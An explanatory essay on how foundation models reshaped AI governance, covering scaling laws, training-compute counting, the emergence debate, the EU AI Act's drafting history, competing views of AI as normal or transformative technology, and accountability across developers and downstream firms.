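# How Foundation Models Changed AI Governance: Accountability, Safety and Systemic Risk

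## What foundation models are and what changed around 2020

A foundation model is an AI model trained on broad data that developers can adapt to many different tasks. The models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are foundation models, and so are many of the systems that generate images or write software. AI governance consists of the laws, standards, audits and company policies meant to keep AI from doing harm and to decide who is responsible when it does. Before 2020, most of that work concerned particular uses of AI, such as face-recognition cameras or programs that read X-rays. Many scholars and lawmakers then came to think that this approach was poorly suited to large models that one company trains and thousands of others build on, and they began to write rules for the models and their developers as well. Judging whether they were right requires some knowledge of how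 these models are made and how much a developer can know about one in advance.

### One model in three products

Suppose a developer trains one large language model, a foundation model trained mainly to predict text. Three other firms build on it. The first makes a tutoring app for schoolchildren, the second a tool that ranks job applications, and the third an assistant that writes code.

The developer begins with pretraining, for which it collects an enormous body of text (web pages, books, computer code). Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model is a long series of arithmetic operations whose results depend on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Given a stretch of text, the model calculates a probability for every token that might come next. The training program compares those probabilities with the actual next token and slightly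 adjusts each parameter to make that token more likely. It repeats this process over hundreds of billions of tokens. Researchers call the method self-supervised because the next token in the text serves as the correct answer, so nobody has to label anything by hand.

Predicting the next line of a worked sum, a CV or a program takes some grasp of fractions, careers or Python, and a large enough model acquires it without being taught any of them as a subject. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), describes current systems similarly, saying that developers use a variety of techniques, but mostly to harness what comes out of training a predictor on a very large corpus.

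The three firms now adapt the model. The tutoring firm only needs prompting. It writes instructions in ordinary language ("help the pupil find the next step, do not give the answer"), perhaps adds a few sample exchanges, and has its app put that text before every question a child types. The model's parameters do not change. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) introduced OpenAI's GPT-3 and showed how well prompting could work. On a set of trivia questions, GPT-3 got 64.3% right from an instruction alone, 68.0% with one worked example in the prompt and 71.2% with several. The last score matched models trained specially for the task under the same conditions. GPT-3 did poorly at judging whether one sentence follows from another, scoring between 34% and 40% on a test where guessing gets about 33%.

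The hiring firm, unlike the tutoring firm, has a file of old applications with the recruiters' decisions attached. It can use them to fine-tune the model, which means continuing to train it on those examples so that its parameters change. Fine-tuning typically takes thousands of labelled examples, sometimes hundreds of thousands, and in 2020 it usually gave better results than prompting. Brown and colleagues also point out that a model fine-tuned on a narrow dataset may rely on accidental features of the data, which in a hiring tool could be a postcode or the name of a school.

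The coding firm might fine-tune the model on a large collection of programs. GitHub, for example, built its assistant Copilot on Codex, an OpenAI model for code.

Schneider (2022), in *Foundation models in brief*, describes the resulting division of labour between providers and adapters of foundation models. The law has since adopted more exact terms. A provider develops the model and places it on the market, a downstream provider builds a product on it, and a deployer, such as a school or employer, uses that product in its own work.

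Since GPT-3, developers have started doing a great deal of further training themselves before other firms use a model. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and the training program strengthens the behavior that scores well. The International AI Safety Report 2026 found that improvements come increasingly from this later stage, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*. A tutoring firm that rents a model in 2026 therefore gets one that already follows instructions well, whereas in 2020 it would have had to coax useful answers from a text predictor.

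### The scaling law

Adaptation explains how one model can serve many purposes, but not why anyone would risk millions of dollars on training a model larger than any built before. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, January 2020) reported measurements that explain a large part of why developers took that risk.

They trained many language models, the smallest with 768 parameters and the largest with 1.5 billion, and recorded the loss of each. Loss is the average penalty a model pays for its predictions. If it gave the true next token a probability of one half, the penalty for that token is 0.69; if it gave only one tenth, the penalty is 2.30. Lower is better. When data was plentiful, the loss L depended on the number of parameters N like this:

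L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

This is a power law, so multiplying N by a given factor always shrinks the loss by the same proportion. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95, a 5% reduction whether the model grows from one million parameters to two million or from one billion to two billion. The team found laws of the same form for the amount of training data (exponent 0.095) and for the amount of computation, if the developer uses it efficiently (exponent 0.050). The returns diminish steeply. Ten times the computation cuts the loss by about 11%, and halving the loss would take roughly a million times the computation.

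The regularity of the trend mattered more to developers than its steepness. A developer could train a handful of small, cheap models, fit a line to their losses and predict the loss of a far larger model before paying for it. It could also stop worrying about much of the design, because changing the model's shape, even varying the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40, had only a slight effect. GPT-3 was the obvious test because it was more than a hundred times larger than any model in the study. Brown and colleagues found that the trend largely held, with perhaps a slight bend in the curve.

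A developer could not predict from the scaling law what a model would be able to do. Loss is an average over all kinds of text, so a model might learn to do long division, or to find security holes in software, while the average barely moved. Kaplan and colleagues compared loss to the growth of an economy, which can be smooth without showing which technologies are behind it, and they warned that smooth improvement might hide "seemingly qualitative changes in capability". The tutoring firm cannot use the scaling law to find out whether the model can explain fractions.

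They also had no theory of why the laws held, so they had no principled way to predict where the laws would stop holding. Their equations contradicted each other if extended far enough, at a point they estimated to be around 10,000 petaflop/s-days of computation (a unit explained below), give or take a factor of ten. GPT-3, published four months later, used 3,640 petaflop/s-days.

Two further limits have become clearer with time. Kaplan, now chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, still regards loss as an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows, where models learn much of what their users pay for. The law also contains no dates, so nobody could have used the 2020 equations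 to predict when loss would begin to fall faster. In November 2026 OpenAI published the losses of 13 of its models, measured on a held-back sample of the company's own code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to them and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. The data cover only one company's code and a few months of the faster decline.

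### Counting training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). For a language model there is a simple approximation:

C = 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter needed to train on one token. Processing the token takes two, a multiplication and an addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many, which adds four. The rule leaves out some of the model's computation, but for models like GPT-3 the omitted part is usually less than a tenth of the total.

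GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens:

6 × (1.75 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹) ≈ 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP

Brown and colleagues report that training GPT-3 took 3.14 × 10²³ operations, a figure based on the exact parameter count, which is slightly under 175 billion. A petaflop/s-day is the number of operations a machine completes in a day at 10¹⁵ operations a second. Such a machine would have needed about ten years to train GPT-3.

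This number is attractive to regulators because a developer can calculate it before training starts, from two quantities it has to choose anyway. Several laws now use it to determine which models they cover. But the same compute can produce quite different models, since a developer can halve the parameters and double the tokens without changing C. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues recommended using most of any increase in compute to enlarge the model, advice that turned out to be wrong. With ten times the compute, they suggested making the model five times larger and giving it only twice the data. GPT-3 was built along similar lines, with fewer than two tokens for each parameter.

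Two years later Rae, Vinyals, Sifre and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and concluded that parameters and training tokens should grow in equal proportion. They tested this by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on the same compute budget as Gopher, which had 280 billion, but with four times as much text. Chinchilla beat both Gopher and GPT-3 across a large range of tasks. Two models trained with the same compute can therefore differ a good deal in ability, and the smaller one also needs less compute to run.

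### A name for these models

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021) introduced the term "foundation model" for a new kind of model that had no agreed name. It defined a foundation model as "any model that is trained on broad data", usually by self-supervision on a large scale, that people can adapt to many different tasks, for example by fine-tuning. The group of more than a hundred people who wrote the paper, most of them at Stanford University, chose the word "foundation" because the model is unfinished and, if it is badly made, its flaws affect the systems people build on it.

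The definition does not depend on a model's size, capability or danger. It covers both GPT-3 and BERT, a 2018 Google language model whose larger version used about one six-hundredth of GPT-3's training compute. Regulating only the most powerful models therefore requires a further test.

The first of two themes in the Stanford report is emergence, which means that a system's behaviour arises from training instead of from anyone's design. Bommasani and colleagues see it growing over three decades. Programs first learned from examples how to do a task, then learned which features of the data to attend to, and with GPT-3 even the ability to pick up a new task from a prompt came out of training. GPT-3's predecessor, GPT-2, had already shown weak signs of this last ability, answering 4% of a set of questions that people had put to Google. Brown and colleagues trained GPT-3 partly to find out whether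 the ability would grow with scale, and GPT-3 answered about 30%. Bommasani and colleagues therefore overstate slightly when they write that nobody had trained for the ability or anticipated it. But suspecting that an ability will improve is very different from knowing what a model will do, and many experts were surprised. Participants in the discussions behind *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) found it remarkable that such abilities came just from enlarging the model and its training data.

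The other theme, homogenization, is the convergence of many applications on the same methods and then on the same few models. By 2021 nearly all the leading language systems were adaptations of BERT or a handful of other models. Any improvement or flaw in the base model can then spread to everything built on it. If the model in our example is prejudiced against a regional way of writing, the tutor may talk down to a child and the hiring tool may score the child's mother lower. Evidence on how often shared models produce shared failures came later. The Stanford paper's greatest concern was the combination of the two themes, with a great many products relying on a model whose abilities and defects nobody had fully mapped.

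Several other terms overlap with "foundation model". "Large language model" is narrower because it excludes foundation models that work mainly with images, sound or proteins. "General-purpose AI model" is the legal term in the EU's AI Act for a model that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The Stanford group considered "general-purpose model" but rejected it because it doesn't convey that the model is unfinished. The two terms cover many of the same models, but the Act's definition is based on what a model can do, while Stanford's is based on how people make and use it. A "frontier model" is one of the most capable models of its time, although some laws define it by training compute. GPT-3 was a frontier model in 2020 and is far from one now, but it is still a foundation model.

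### Governance before 2020

By 2020, governments, companies and academics had been working on AI governance for years, and much of what they had produced was statements of principle. In 2019 an expert group appointed by the European Commission published ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI, and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, adopted AI principles calling for fairness, transparency and accountability. Neither document was legally binding.

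In their 2018 audit *Gender Shades*, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from the face, using photographs of 1,270 people. The worst program misclassified 34.7% of darker-skinned women, while none misclassified more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. An audit like this is possible because the program performs a single task, each photograph has a label to check the answer against, and the vendor is known.

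Where binding rules existed, they mostly applied to specific uses of AI. A 2019 Illinois law required employers to notify applicants and get their consent before using AI to analyse a video interview. That same year, San Francisco barred its police and other city departments from using face recognition. The US Food and Drug Administration treated diagnostic software as a medical device.

This approach makes sense because, as Bommasani and colleagues grant, the social effects of a particular system with particular users are much easier to reason about than those of a model that could be used anywhere. An auditor in 2019 would have known how to assess the hiring tool, and employment law already applied to the firms using it. The tutoring app might have interested an education authority, and the coding assistant would probably have interested nobody. None of these bodies would have had much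 reason to contact the developer that trained the model underneath all three.

GPT-3 is far weaker than what that developer would be selling today. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, once estimated that GPT-3 had a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person nine seconds. By February 2026, using a later version of the measure, it put the best model at 14 and a half hours. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that models were still improving fast and becoming harder to measure. Models remain weaker at tasks where success is hard to check. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

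## The argument that scaling was a turning point for governance

An auditor in 2019 could assess the hiring tool without ever learning who had trained the model inside it. People who thought this had to change made an argument with four premises:

1. One foundation model serves many uses, including some that nobody listed in advance.
2. Nobody can fully foresee a model's abilities before its developer trains it.
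3. A few developers make choices that every later user inherits.
4. Earlier AI rules bound particular uses and users, and did not reach models.

They concluded that governance must also reach the model and its developer.

The conclusion doesn't quite follow. Electricity also has uses that nobody listed, and a few companies generate most of it, but nobody holds them responsible for a faulty toaster. The conclusion also depends on an unstated assumption that a model's developer can prevent some harms more effectively than anyone further down the chain. Much of the disagreement about the argument is about this assumption.

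### Uses that nobody listed

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez et al., 2022) describes an early example from the computer game AI Dungeon. The game's makers fine-tuned GPT-3 for fantasy role-play, but players found that with the right inputs they could get it to discuss anything, so a game account gave them access to the full range of GPT-3's abilities.

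The team, at the AI company Anthropic, then tested whether its own language models could predict if a person under arrest would reoffend, a task nobody had built them for. Some American courts use a commercial program called COMPAS for this, and the news organisation ProPublica had published its scores for more than 7,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida. The researchers gave the models a short description of each defendant. Larger models were more accurate, and the largest, with 52 billion parameters, reached 63%, compared with 66% for COMPAS.

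The largest language model was also biased in much the same way as COMPAS. Among people who did not go on to reoffend, COMPAS wrongly flagged Black defendants at 1.92 times the rate for white defendants. For the language model, the ratio was 1.5 when the description left out race and 2.21 when it included race. Ganguli and colleagues think nobody should use a language model to predict reoffending. They ran the experiment because both the ability and the bias had appeared as models got larger, without anyone intending either.

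A list of approved purposes clearly won't constrain a model like that, but it doesn't follow that the developer should be held responsible for the result. If a court used a chatbot to decide on bail, a rule on criminal justice would naturally cover it, whoever had trained the model, as long as the rule applied to what the court did and not to the model's stated purpose.

### Are the surprises real?

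Ganguli and colleagues argue that particular abilities can arrive abruptly even though a developer can predict a model's average performance from the scaling law, much as one day's weather is harder to predict than the seasonal average. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1% of three-digit additions right. The version with 13 billion got 8%, and the full model, with 175 billion, got 80%. Small versions of DeepMind's Gopher scored below 30% on a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, where guessing gets 25%, and the largest scored 60%. In the team's experience, such jumps happened on a minority of tasks but were not especially rare.

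*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if large models have it and small ones lack it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the small models' results. The paper collects dozens of examples, including success on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 did no better than chance at any size, and its developers, Brown and colleagues, wrongly suspected that its architecture or training objective was to blame. Google later trained PaLM, a model of the same general design, with about eight times as much compute, and it beat chance.

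A year later three Stanford researchers argued that the jumps came from the way people had marked the tests. The argument by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), starts from the scaling law. Suppose the loss per token falls smoothly as the number of parameters N grows. The probability p that the model gets one token right is then

p = exp(−loss)

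Suppose a model is tested on a sum whose answer has five digits, one token each, and the answer counts as correct only if all five are right. If the model gets each digit right with probability p, and errors are independent (not strictly true, but close enough here), the chance of a correct answer is p⁵.

| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting all five right | Average number of wrong digits |
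|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 2.5 |
| 70% | 17% | 1.5 |
| 90% | 59% | 0.5 |
| 97% | 86% | 0.15 |

The first and third columns improve steadily, while the middle one stays near zero and then rises sharply. A model with a 3% chance of getting each question right may well score zero on a test with a few dozen questions, which makes the jump look even sharper. The same arithmetic makes GPT-3's improvement at addition look less sudden. If a three-digit sum has three digits to get right, scores of 8% and 80% correspond to about 43% and 93% accuracy per digit, and a score under 1% corresponds to anything below 22%.

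Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on the GPT-3 family with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, the sharp rise in performance became smooth. When they kept all-or-nothing scoring but added many more test questions, even the smallest models did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests and the source of many of the claimed cases of emergence, they found that more than 92% of those cases appeared under two scoring methods, neither of which gives partial credit. They also produced apparent emergence in image models, where nobody had reported any, by choosing a strict enough scoring method.

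In *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage*, Schaeffer told Stanford HAI that bigger models perform better, but that there is no evidence that the whole is greater than the sum of its parts. That conclusion is too reassuring for governance, because harm often depends on complete success. A program for breaking into a server either works or doesn't, and an attacker who gets nine out of ten steps right still fails. An all-or-nothing metric may therefore be the one that matters to a regulator, even if a metric that gives partial credit describes the model better.

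Wei and colleagues had also anticipated part of the objection. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that loss was already improving in small models whose scores were still near random. But they could not use the loss to predict the model size at which scores would rise sharply. When Quanta Magazine covered the Stanford work, other scientists told the magazine that the idea of emergence still held.

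Since then researchers have become better at forecasting. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) reports that, across a testbed of 25 training datasets, smooth measures made five well-known benchmarks more than 80% predictable from models using 0.01% of the target compute. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) presents a method for predicting, during a training run, when a model will acquire induction heads, small mechanisms that let it continue a pattern from earlier in the text. The forecasts included margins of error and passed a test whose terms the researchers had set in advance.

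All these methods begin with an ability that someone has already chosen to measure. In 2021 they would not have led anyone to check whether a language model could score defendants. They are also weaker at predicting the effects of changes made after pretraining. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) points out that such changes can leave models trained with similar compute far apart in ability. The premise therefore survives in a weaker form. Developers can often get advance warning of an ability they are looking for, but they can't look for everything. That favours duties to keep testing a model during training and after release over a requirement to certify in advance what it will do.

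### How well people predicted 2026

Even when an ability could have been foreseen, people may not have foreseen it. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would reach 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. His forecast was higher than most on the forecasting panel he had joined. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years.

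Superforecasters, who have an excellent record on geopolitical questions, made the least accurate forecasts. AI experts did better but still underestimated the pace of progress. Leaders of AI companies were, on the whole, slightly too optimistic.

Some independent forecasters also expected faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, published by a small group in April 2025, described a scenario of very fast progress. Two members of the group, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of that pace, and they later raised the figure to 75%. Todd adds that most forecasters, including him, correctly expected little effect on employment and GDP by now.

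This is good evidence that experts misjudge the speed of progress, but weaker evidence for surprise in the sense Ganguli and colleagues meant, because every forecast concerned a test or milestone that somebody had already thought to ask about. Todd also traces his errors to ordinary causes. He had not known whether a faster trend that began in 2024 would last, and he had not realized that, on this kind of curve, going from 2% to 4% is as large a step as going from 10% to 20%. His forecasts improved after he corrected both mistakes at the end of 2025. Legislatures face a harder forecasting problem, because they have to write rules for models that will appear several years after the vote.

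### What later users inherit

Some of the best support for the premise about inherited choices comes from researchers who did not think large models had brought a new kind of danger. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues traced the likely harms of language models to familiar causes, above all careless data collection. Collecting more text did not necessarily add more points of view. OpenAI gathered text for GPT-2 by following links posted on Reddit, and a 2016 survey had found that 67% of Reddit's American users were men and 64% were under 30. Another widely used collection excluded every page containing any of about 400 words, mostly related to sex, which probably also removed much writing by gay and transgender people about their own lives.

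Bender and her colleagues also objected to the energy used in training and warned that readers easily mistake fluent text for understanding. They recommended that developers plan before they build, collect no more data than they can document, and ask whether a larger model is worth having. Gebru lost her job at Google in a dispute over the paper. She said the company had fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation.

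This is a continuity argument, since the harms are old and can be explained without a theory of emergence. It undercuts the premise about unforeseeable abilities, because anyone who had read the Reddit survey could have foreseen this problem. But it strengthens the case for extending duties to the developer. If the harm starts in the training data, the developer who chose that data has to be responsible for it, because the hiring firm cannot change which web pages the model was trained on and usually cannot find out which ones were used.

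Few organisations were making such choices, though they were spread across several countries and their number was growing. Ganguli and colleagues found that, besides OpenAI, those that had announced a language model on GPT-3's scale by early 2022 were AI21 Labs in Israel; Baidu, Huawei and Inspur in China; Naver in South Korea; and DeepMind, Google, and Microsoft working with NVIDIA. The models that anyone could download free had at most 20 billion parameters. A later section covers how concentrated the market became and whether systems built on the same model make the same mistakes.

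### How the AI Act came to cover models

The history of the EU's AI Act is a good test of the premise that earlier rules did not cover models, because lawmakers started with a law about uses of AI and rewrote it while the technology changed. In the EU, the Commission proposes a law, then the Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, each settle on their own version and negotiate.

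The Commission's proposal of April 2021 classified AI systems by intended purpose. It banned a few purposes and put heavier duties on a list of high-risk ones, including sorting job applications. The mid-2023 commentary *A law for foundation models* explains that this design came from EU product-safety law, which had worked well for products such as toys and toasters. A foundation model has no single intended purpose, so the proposal put no duties on a company merely for developing one. The duties fell on whichever company gave the model a purpose. Our hiring firm would have had to vouch for training data it had never seen, or risk a fine of up to 4% of its worldwide turnover.

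The Council's negotiators noticed the gap early. In November 2021, when Slovenia chaired the talks, they discussed a clause confirming that general-purpose systems were mostly outside the law. France took over the chair and reversed this approach in 2022. The version that ministers adopted on 6 December 2022 would have applied the high-risk requirements to any general-purpose system that somebody might use for a high-risk purpose, once the Commission had worked out how to adapt them. A developer could have avoided these requirements by stating in its instructions, in good faith, that nobody should use the system for anything high-risk. The Council was still thinking in terms of uses, so a developer's obligations depended on what its customers might do with the system and what it had told them not to do.

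Article 28b, which Parliament added in its text of June 2023, would have placed nine duties on the developer of any foundation model, whatever the model's use. Developers would have had to identify and reduce foreseeable risks with the help of independent experts, test the model for safety and cybersecurity, and write documentation that the firms building on it could use. Parliament made the change because the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 had made the subject urgent, and because its members worried about leaving small European firms responsible for decisions made in California.

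Article 28b would have put the same duties on OpenAI as on a small company or a university group. *A law for foundation models* warned that this would entrench the leading firms, which could afford to comply, and proposed full duties only for "systemic" models. The Commission would designate systemic models much as it already designated very large online platforms, using measures such as investment, training compute and number of users.

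By the autumn of 2023, Parliament, the Council and the Commission disagreed about how to regulate foundation models, as Lenhart, Adams and colleagues summarise in a guide to AI definitions from Aspen Digital. Parliament wanted disclosures from every foundation model. The Council leaned towards a code of conduct because it feared holding back young European companies, and France, Germany and Italy pushed hard for such a code in November. The Commission proposed tiers, which the December 2023 deal adopted. All developers of general-purpose models would have to document them, inform downstream providers, respect copyright law and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of models with systemic risk would also have to evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP would be presumed to pose systemic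 risk.

The lower of the two tiers mostly gives the hiring firm information that only the developer has, and it would be justified even if no model had ever surprised anybody. The upper tier makes sense only if some models have dangerous abilities that somebody needs to look for.

The premise about earlier rules holds for laws written specifically about AI but is exaggerated for law in general. At the end of March 2023, with the AI Act still under negotiation, Italy's data protection authority used a 2016 privacy law to order OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. OpenAI took ChatGPT offline there for about a month and brought it back with clearer notices, a way for people to object to the use of their data, and an age check. An existing law reached a model's developer quickly, but only on the matters that privacy law covers.

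### AI as normal technology

The fullest case for continuity comes from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean that AI changes society only as fast as people build products with it and organisations learn to use them, which takes decades, and that people can stay in control without drastic new policies. The term includes important technologies, such as electricity and the internet. They argue that drastic policies would make things worse if AI does turn out to be normal.

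Narayanan and Kapoor spelled out what this means for regulating models in a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*. It responds to the journalist Derek Thompson, who had made roughly the argument from surprise. Thompson thinks that AI has emergent risks that even its developers don't know about, and that this may justify stopping companies from releasing a product. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that controls on nuclear weapons were just about enforceable because bombs need enriched uranium. AI has no such bottleneck, since the methods are public and the best models are, by their estimate, a few months ahead of those anyone can download. A government that seriously wanted to keep dangerous abilities from spreading would have to license models, then restrict open ones, then perhaps control what researchers may publish.

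They prefer resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. When computer worms began causing billions of dollars in damage, nobody restricted access to computers. Companies paid people to report flaws, tested software automatically and issued patches faster. Tools that find security flaws far faster than any human have been free to download for years, and defenders have benefited because they know their own systems best. For biological weapons, governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA, which helps whether or not the buyer had help from an AI.

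Narayanan and Kapoor concede that attackers can use a new ability the day it appears, so the slow adoption that protects workers from sudden unemployment doesn't protect anyone from attacks. This weakens the comparison with electricity. They expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk, and they allow that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare. A few months may make a big difference to a hospital that is patching its systems.

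Their position is much closer to the AI Act's lower tier than their reputation suggests. They say both camps agree on transparency, auditing and legal protection for safety researchers. They mainly oppose government control over releases, which goes further than the conclusion the four premises were meant to support.

The gap has narrowed further since. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call advanced AI transformative, expect its abilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research. Bommasani led the Stanford report that named foundation models. The three place themselves on a chart whose axes show how seriously people take AI's potential and the obstacles between an ability and its effects. They argue that many AI executives and some of the industry's fiercest critics rate the potential high and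 ignore the obstacles, while others treat existing institutions as fixed and want the technology to fit round them. They think the quadrant for people who take both seriously is nearly empty.

Part of their evidence is a growing gap in AI performance between tasks with checkable answers and open-ended ones. When they had AI agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. Critics doubt that such obstacles will last. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, disputes that advanced AI will spread slowly, that progress has strict speed limits and that society should put off preparing for speculative risks. Todd's scores favour the critics on abilities and the normal-technology camp on the economy. Neither result settles how long defenders will have between a dangerous ability's first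 appearance and its spread, and the length of that interval matters most to whether the benefits of controlling releases outweigh the drawbacks.

### Who gained from talk of a turning point

Another objection is that the leading firms promoted the idea because it suited them. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan (2025) accuses technology leaders of presenting godlike AI as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can make it safe. A company that warns its product may be dangerous also implies that the product is powerful, and a law that only rich companies can obey would protect them from competition.

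OpenAI's lobbying does not fit well with the claim that AI companies promoted the idea of a turning point to have smaller competitors regulated out of business. In September 2022 the company sent EU officials a paper arguing that "by itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system" and that any risk lay in particular uses, as Billy Perrigo of *Time* magazine reported the following June. This was the continuity view, though OpenAI had perhaps the most to gain from talk of a turning point. In May 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, told a US Senate committee that new laws should not hold back small companies and open-source projects, which also counts against the claim, although he may only have been being polite. The companies seem to have favored the idea of a turning point more in speeches than in binding rules.

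Self-interest would not make the premises false, but it is a reason to check evidence that comes from the firms themselves. Several of the papers on both scaling and surprise come from these firms. Ganguli and colleagues worked at Anthropic, and many of the team behind *Emergent Abilities* worked at Google. Outsiders can check such evidence, as Stanford researchers did in their critique of emergence. They could test GPT-3 because OpenAI sold access to it, but for most of the other models they had only published scores.

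### When the turn happened

People who accept that there was a turning point still disagree about when it came, and there are at least four candidates.

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2 but published only a small version, fearing that people would use the full model to produce spam and fake news. It released larger versions in stages and the full model in November, having seen no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI was governing the model itself, before anyone had built a product on it. The episode also illustrates the argument Narayanan and Kapoor later made, since two recent Brown University graduates had trained and published their own copy by August.

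On technical grounds, GPT-3, released in 2020, has the best claim to be the turning point. It made prompting good enough for a firm with no machine-learning staff to adapt a model. Within about a year, other developers began rushing to produce models on the same scale. The European Commission published its proposal for the AI Act 11 months after GPT-3 and included no provisions for such models. It had done most of the preparation in 2019 and 2020, when they were still niche.

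*A law for foundation models* suggests 30 November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, as the turning point. The underlying model, GPT-3.5, was an improved relative of GPT-3 rather than a major technical break. The change came from millions of people, including politicians, trying it for themselves. Lenhart and colleagues write that EU policymakers then suddenly had to fit such tools into a law about narrow uses. That describes the Parliament's experience better than the Council's. Ministers adopted their text on general-purpose systems six days after ChatGPT's release, but their officials had been arguing over it for a year. ChatGPT's release explains the urgency of what came next and the shape of Article 28b, but not how the effort to regulate general-purpose systems began.

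The last candidate is 2023 itself. China issued rules for generative AI, the White House obtained voluntary commitments from leading developers, and Britain held an international summit on AI safety. In October President Biden signed an executive order that defined a "dual-use foundation model". Much like Stanford's definition, this one started with broad data and self-supervision, but it also required at least tens of billions of parameters and high performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons or automating cyberattacks. By then the administration was more concerned with a few dangerous capabilities a model might have than with its many uses.

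The technical change was gradual and largely complete by 2020. European officials began to respond in 2021, and most other governments waited until 2023.

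## Who answers for a model that many others build on

Giving developers duties does not settle what they should answer for once other firms have altered a model and resold it. A hospital, for example, might use the hiring tool described earlier to choose which nurses to interview. The hospital pays the hiring firm for the tool, and the hiring firm pays the developer for the model it fine-tuned. If the tool rejects good nurses, any of the three may have caused it, and each can blame the other two.

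### What accountability means

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, the political scientist Mark Bovens (2007) calls accountability one of the "golden concepts that no one can be against", and companies readily apply the word to themselves. In a later article, *Two Concepts of Accountability*, he distinguishes this use of the word, as praise for good conduct, from accountability as a mechanism for holding an actor to account.

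Research on AI has largely adopted his definition of the mechanism, in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a court, a parliament, an auditor or a journalist. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Applying the definition means specifying who answers, to whom, for what and with what consequences. The hospital, for example, might have to answer to an employment tribunal for how it chose whom to interview, and the tribunal could order it to pay compensation.

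Responsibility, liability and transparency can each exist without the others, though people often treat them as the same thing. A recruiter who made biased decisions ten years ago bears some responsibility for a tool trained on those decisions, but nobody will ask her to explain herself. Liability is a legal duty to pay or accept some other penalty, and a firm can be liable even if it did nothing wrong. Transparency means making information available, which helps a forum do its work, but a company can publish a 200-page report that nobody has the right to question.

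### Many hands

When many people contribute to an outcome, it is hard to tell who should answer for it. Political scientists were already calling this the problem of many hands when the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied it to software in 1996. She and three co-authors updated her argument for machine learning in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022). One group defines the task a model will learn, others collect the data, train many versions and pick the best, and others monitor how it performs in use. A bias can enter at any of these steps and grow at the next. A firm that starts from another developer's pre-trained model adds everyone who worked on that model. The developer designed it for general use, while the firm has one particular use in mind. Cooper and colleagues think the developer may deserve part of the blame if it never made clear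 what the model was unsuitable for.

Nissenbaum had also described how software companies dismiss faults as unavoidable bugs, how people blame the computer, and how companies keep ownership of a program while disclaiming liability for it. Machine learning makes the bug excuse more plausible because people expect a model to make some mistakes. If the hiring firm advertises that its tool agrees with expert recruiters 94% of the time, it can dismiss every rejection of a good nurse as part of the expected 6% disagreement.

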